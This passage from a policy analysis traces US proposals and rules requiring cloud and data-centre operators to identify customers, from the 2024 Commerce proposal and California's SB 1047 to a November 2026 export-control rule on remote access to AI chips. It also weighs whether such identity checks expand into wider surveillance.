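There is little sign that the 2024 proposal itself led to wider monitoring. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finished it, and the part on AI training lost its legal basis in January 2025. But the idea that computing suppliers should identify their customers has spread, first to a California bill that failed and then to US export controls.

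This question reflects a worry that once providers must identify customers for one purpose, lawmakers will extend the duty to more customers and more purposes. None of the main civil-liberties objectors seems to have made this argument in 2024, and it does not appear in the Center for Democracy & Technology's comment. The Global Network Initiative came closest. It objected to making the collection and forced disclosure of personal information a precondition for cybersecurity, and wrote that the proposal "sends the wrong message" about how to secure a free and open internet. The group was criticizing the example America would set and made no prediction about later American rules.

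The proposal's history gives some support to the worry that identity checks will lead to wider monitoring. The 2021 order was about hacking. In 2023 President Biden added AI training as a second purpose, before any provider had identified a customer under the 2021 order.

### What became of the proposal

Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposed rule since comments closed in April 2024. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. A proposed rule doesn't expire, so Commerce could still finalize this one, though after more than two years it would probably want new comments.

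The proposal carried out parts of two executive orders, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025. That order had directed Commerce to require the AI-training reports, with an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and to make foreign resellers check identities. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) remains in force, but it gives its powers to the president, so Commerce could not confidently revive the reports without a new order.

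Executive Order 13984, the 2021 order on hacking, appears to still be in force. It provides a legal basis for the identity checks as long as the president renews the emergency over hacking each year, but no rule requiring the checks is in force. The AI-training reports have neither a legal basis nor a rule in force. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, had asked the government to revise or rescind the order, calling such checks costly and ineffective.

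### California's computing-cluster duty

The best evidence for the precedent objection is Senate Bill 1047, a California AI safety bill introduced nine days after Commerce published its proposal. Most of the bill dealt with AI developers, but one section covered companies that operate large computing clusters. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to keep the IP addresses from which the customer logged in, and the date and time of each login.

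Much of that list matches Executive Order 13984 almost word for word, including the cryptocurrency wallet. The bill left out the national identification number and, more importantly, the word "foreign," so an American company would have had to identify itself on the same terms as a Chinese one. Operators would have had to keep compliance records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

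A list written to catch foreign hackers appeared in a state AI safety bill that applied to everyone, which is just the kind of change critics predict. But the duty would have fallen on a handful of well-known companies and hardly ever on an individual, because the bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. Senate Bill 53, the narrower AI safety law that California passed in 2025, does not require customer identification.

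### The case for checking who rents AI chips

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had argued for such duties in October 2023 in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them. Egan and Heim thought that controlling rentals would be more precise than controlling sales. A provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a shipped chip is hard to get back.

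Egan and Heim proposed a computing threshold that the government would adjust as technology changed, so that the checks would apply only to developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. They also expected the scheme to give officials early warning of sudden advances in AI.

Heim, Egan and other researchers went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), arguing that providers could verify what customers were doing and help enforce AI rules against them. Providers could often identify a large training run and estimate its size from information they already held, without reading the customer's data. This would be much less intrusive than inspecting files, but it would still turn a check on who the customer is into a check on what the customer does, which is the kind of expansion the precedent objection is about.

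The U.S. Commerce Department concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, a data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the use of chips that export controls barred anyone from shipping to China.

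The Commerce Department began to ask for customer checks in January 2026, when it revised its policy on licenses to sell certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes among its conditions that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. That company may well be in China, where the law already requires internet companies to register users under their real names.

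### The November 2026 rule

A much broader measure took effect on November 19, 2026. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Unusually, the bureau credited the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

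Under the rule, a company needs a license to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, but the data center can be anywhere. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

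The duty to identify customers follows from the license requirement. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls for "robust due diligence" by data centers and chip exporters on whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent would count as a Chinese customer.

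The diligence has to continue after the chips arrive, because a data center's operator or owner will need a license if the data center later starts supplying a significant volume of computing to such customers. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so an operator relying on the exemption will have to find out what its customer uses the chips for.

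"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that Commerce uses to decide which chips to control and set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula for a chip is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, at peak) × (length in bits of the numbers involved)

The factor of 2 is there because each step consists of two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s together reach the threshold.

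The São Paulo university group's 64 rented chips would total about 1,000,000 TPP if they were H100s, a twelfth of the new rule's threshold, and Brazil is not under an arms embargo. About 760 H100s would reach that threshold, but at the speed assumed for the São Paulo group, they would need about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that required a report under Executive Order 14110. The new rule can therefore apply to AI projects much too small to have required a report under the old order, provided the customer has ties to a listed country.

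### How the two measures compare

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom suppliers must identify | Foreign customers of American cloud providers, including individuals | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| At what scale | Any account, even a free trial | More than 12,000,000 TPP, in one data center or several linked ones |
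| What they keep | Names, addresses, payment details and login records, until two years after the account closes | Evidence of due diligence on customers and their owners |
| What Commerce receives | A yearly certification, and reports on foreigners' large AI training runs | License applications, and reports on some chip shipments |

The 2026 rule affects far fewer people than the proposal would have. It does not affect an activist in Hanoi who rents one small server, for example. It also builds on export regulations, which generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years, rather than requiring a new list of personal details about every foreign user.

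The interim final rule shares a weakness with the 2024 proposal, because an operator can't identify its Chinese customers without asking the others where they are based. The threshold may make this worse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a total across a data center or a group of linked ones, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves customers from the listed countries. If the total combines all such customers, an operator will need to know about the small ones too. Still, asking a business where its headquarters are is much less intrusive than asking a person for a passport.

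The government will probably receive less customer information routinely. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that overseas data centers serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users. They wouldn't have to send Commerce a list of every customer, so it would mostly learn names when someone applied for a license. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) might again restrict an American company from naming a customer in an application, but a customer who needs the license to keep its service has an obvious reason to consent.

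The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule's summary doesn't describe these as reports on the people who rent computing time.

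### Did one rule lead to the other?

The proposal probably has not led to wider monitoring. The 2026 rule is based on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and has a different purpose. Morrison Foerster places it in a series of chip controls that began in October 2022, more than a year before the 2024 proposal. A more immediate cause was US officials' suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia, was diverting Nvidia chips to China. The government would have had reason to close the rental gap even if nobody had proposed identity checks for ordinary cloud customers.

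A looser version of the precedent objection holds up better. Officials worried about hacking, then AI safety, then China's access to chips, and each time someone proposed that computing suppliers find out more about their customers. But the measures did not steadily widen, since the one that became law covers fewer customers than the one that stalled.

The 2026 rule could still expand. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five that now need licenses for chip shipments. The House has passed a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access more generally. Faster chips will also widen the rule's reach even if its text stays the same. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the threshold that takes 760 H100s.

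Civil-liberties groups had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, because Commerce issued it without the usual notice. None of the groups that opposed the 2024 proposal had apparently responded publicly by early December 2026. They may object less to a rule aimed at companies that rent hundreds of AI chips. Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027.
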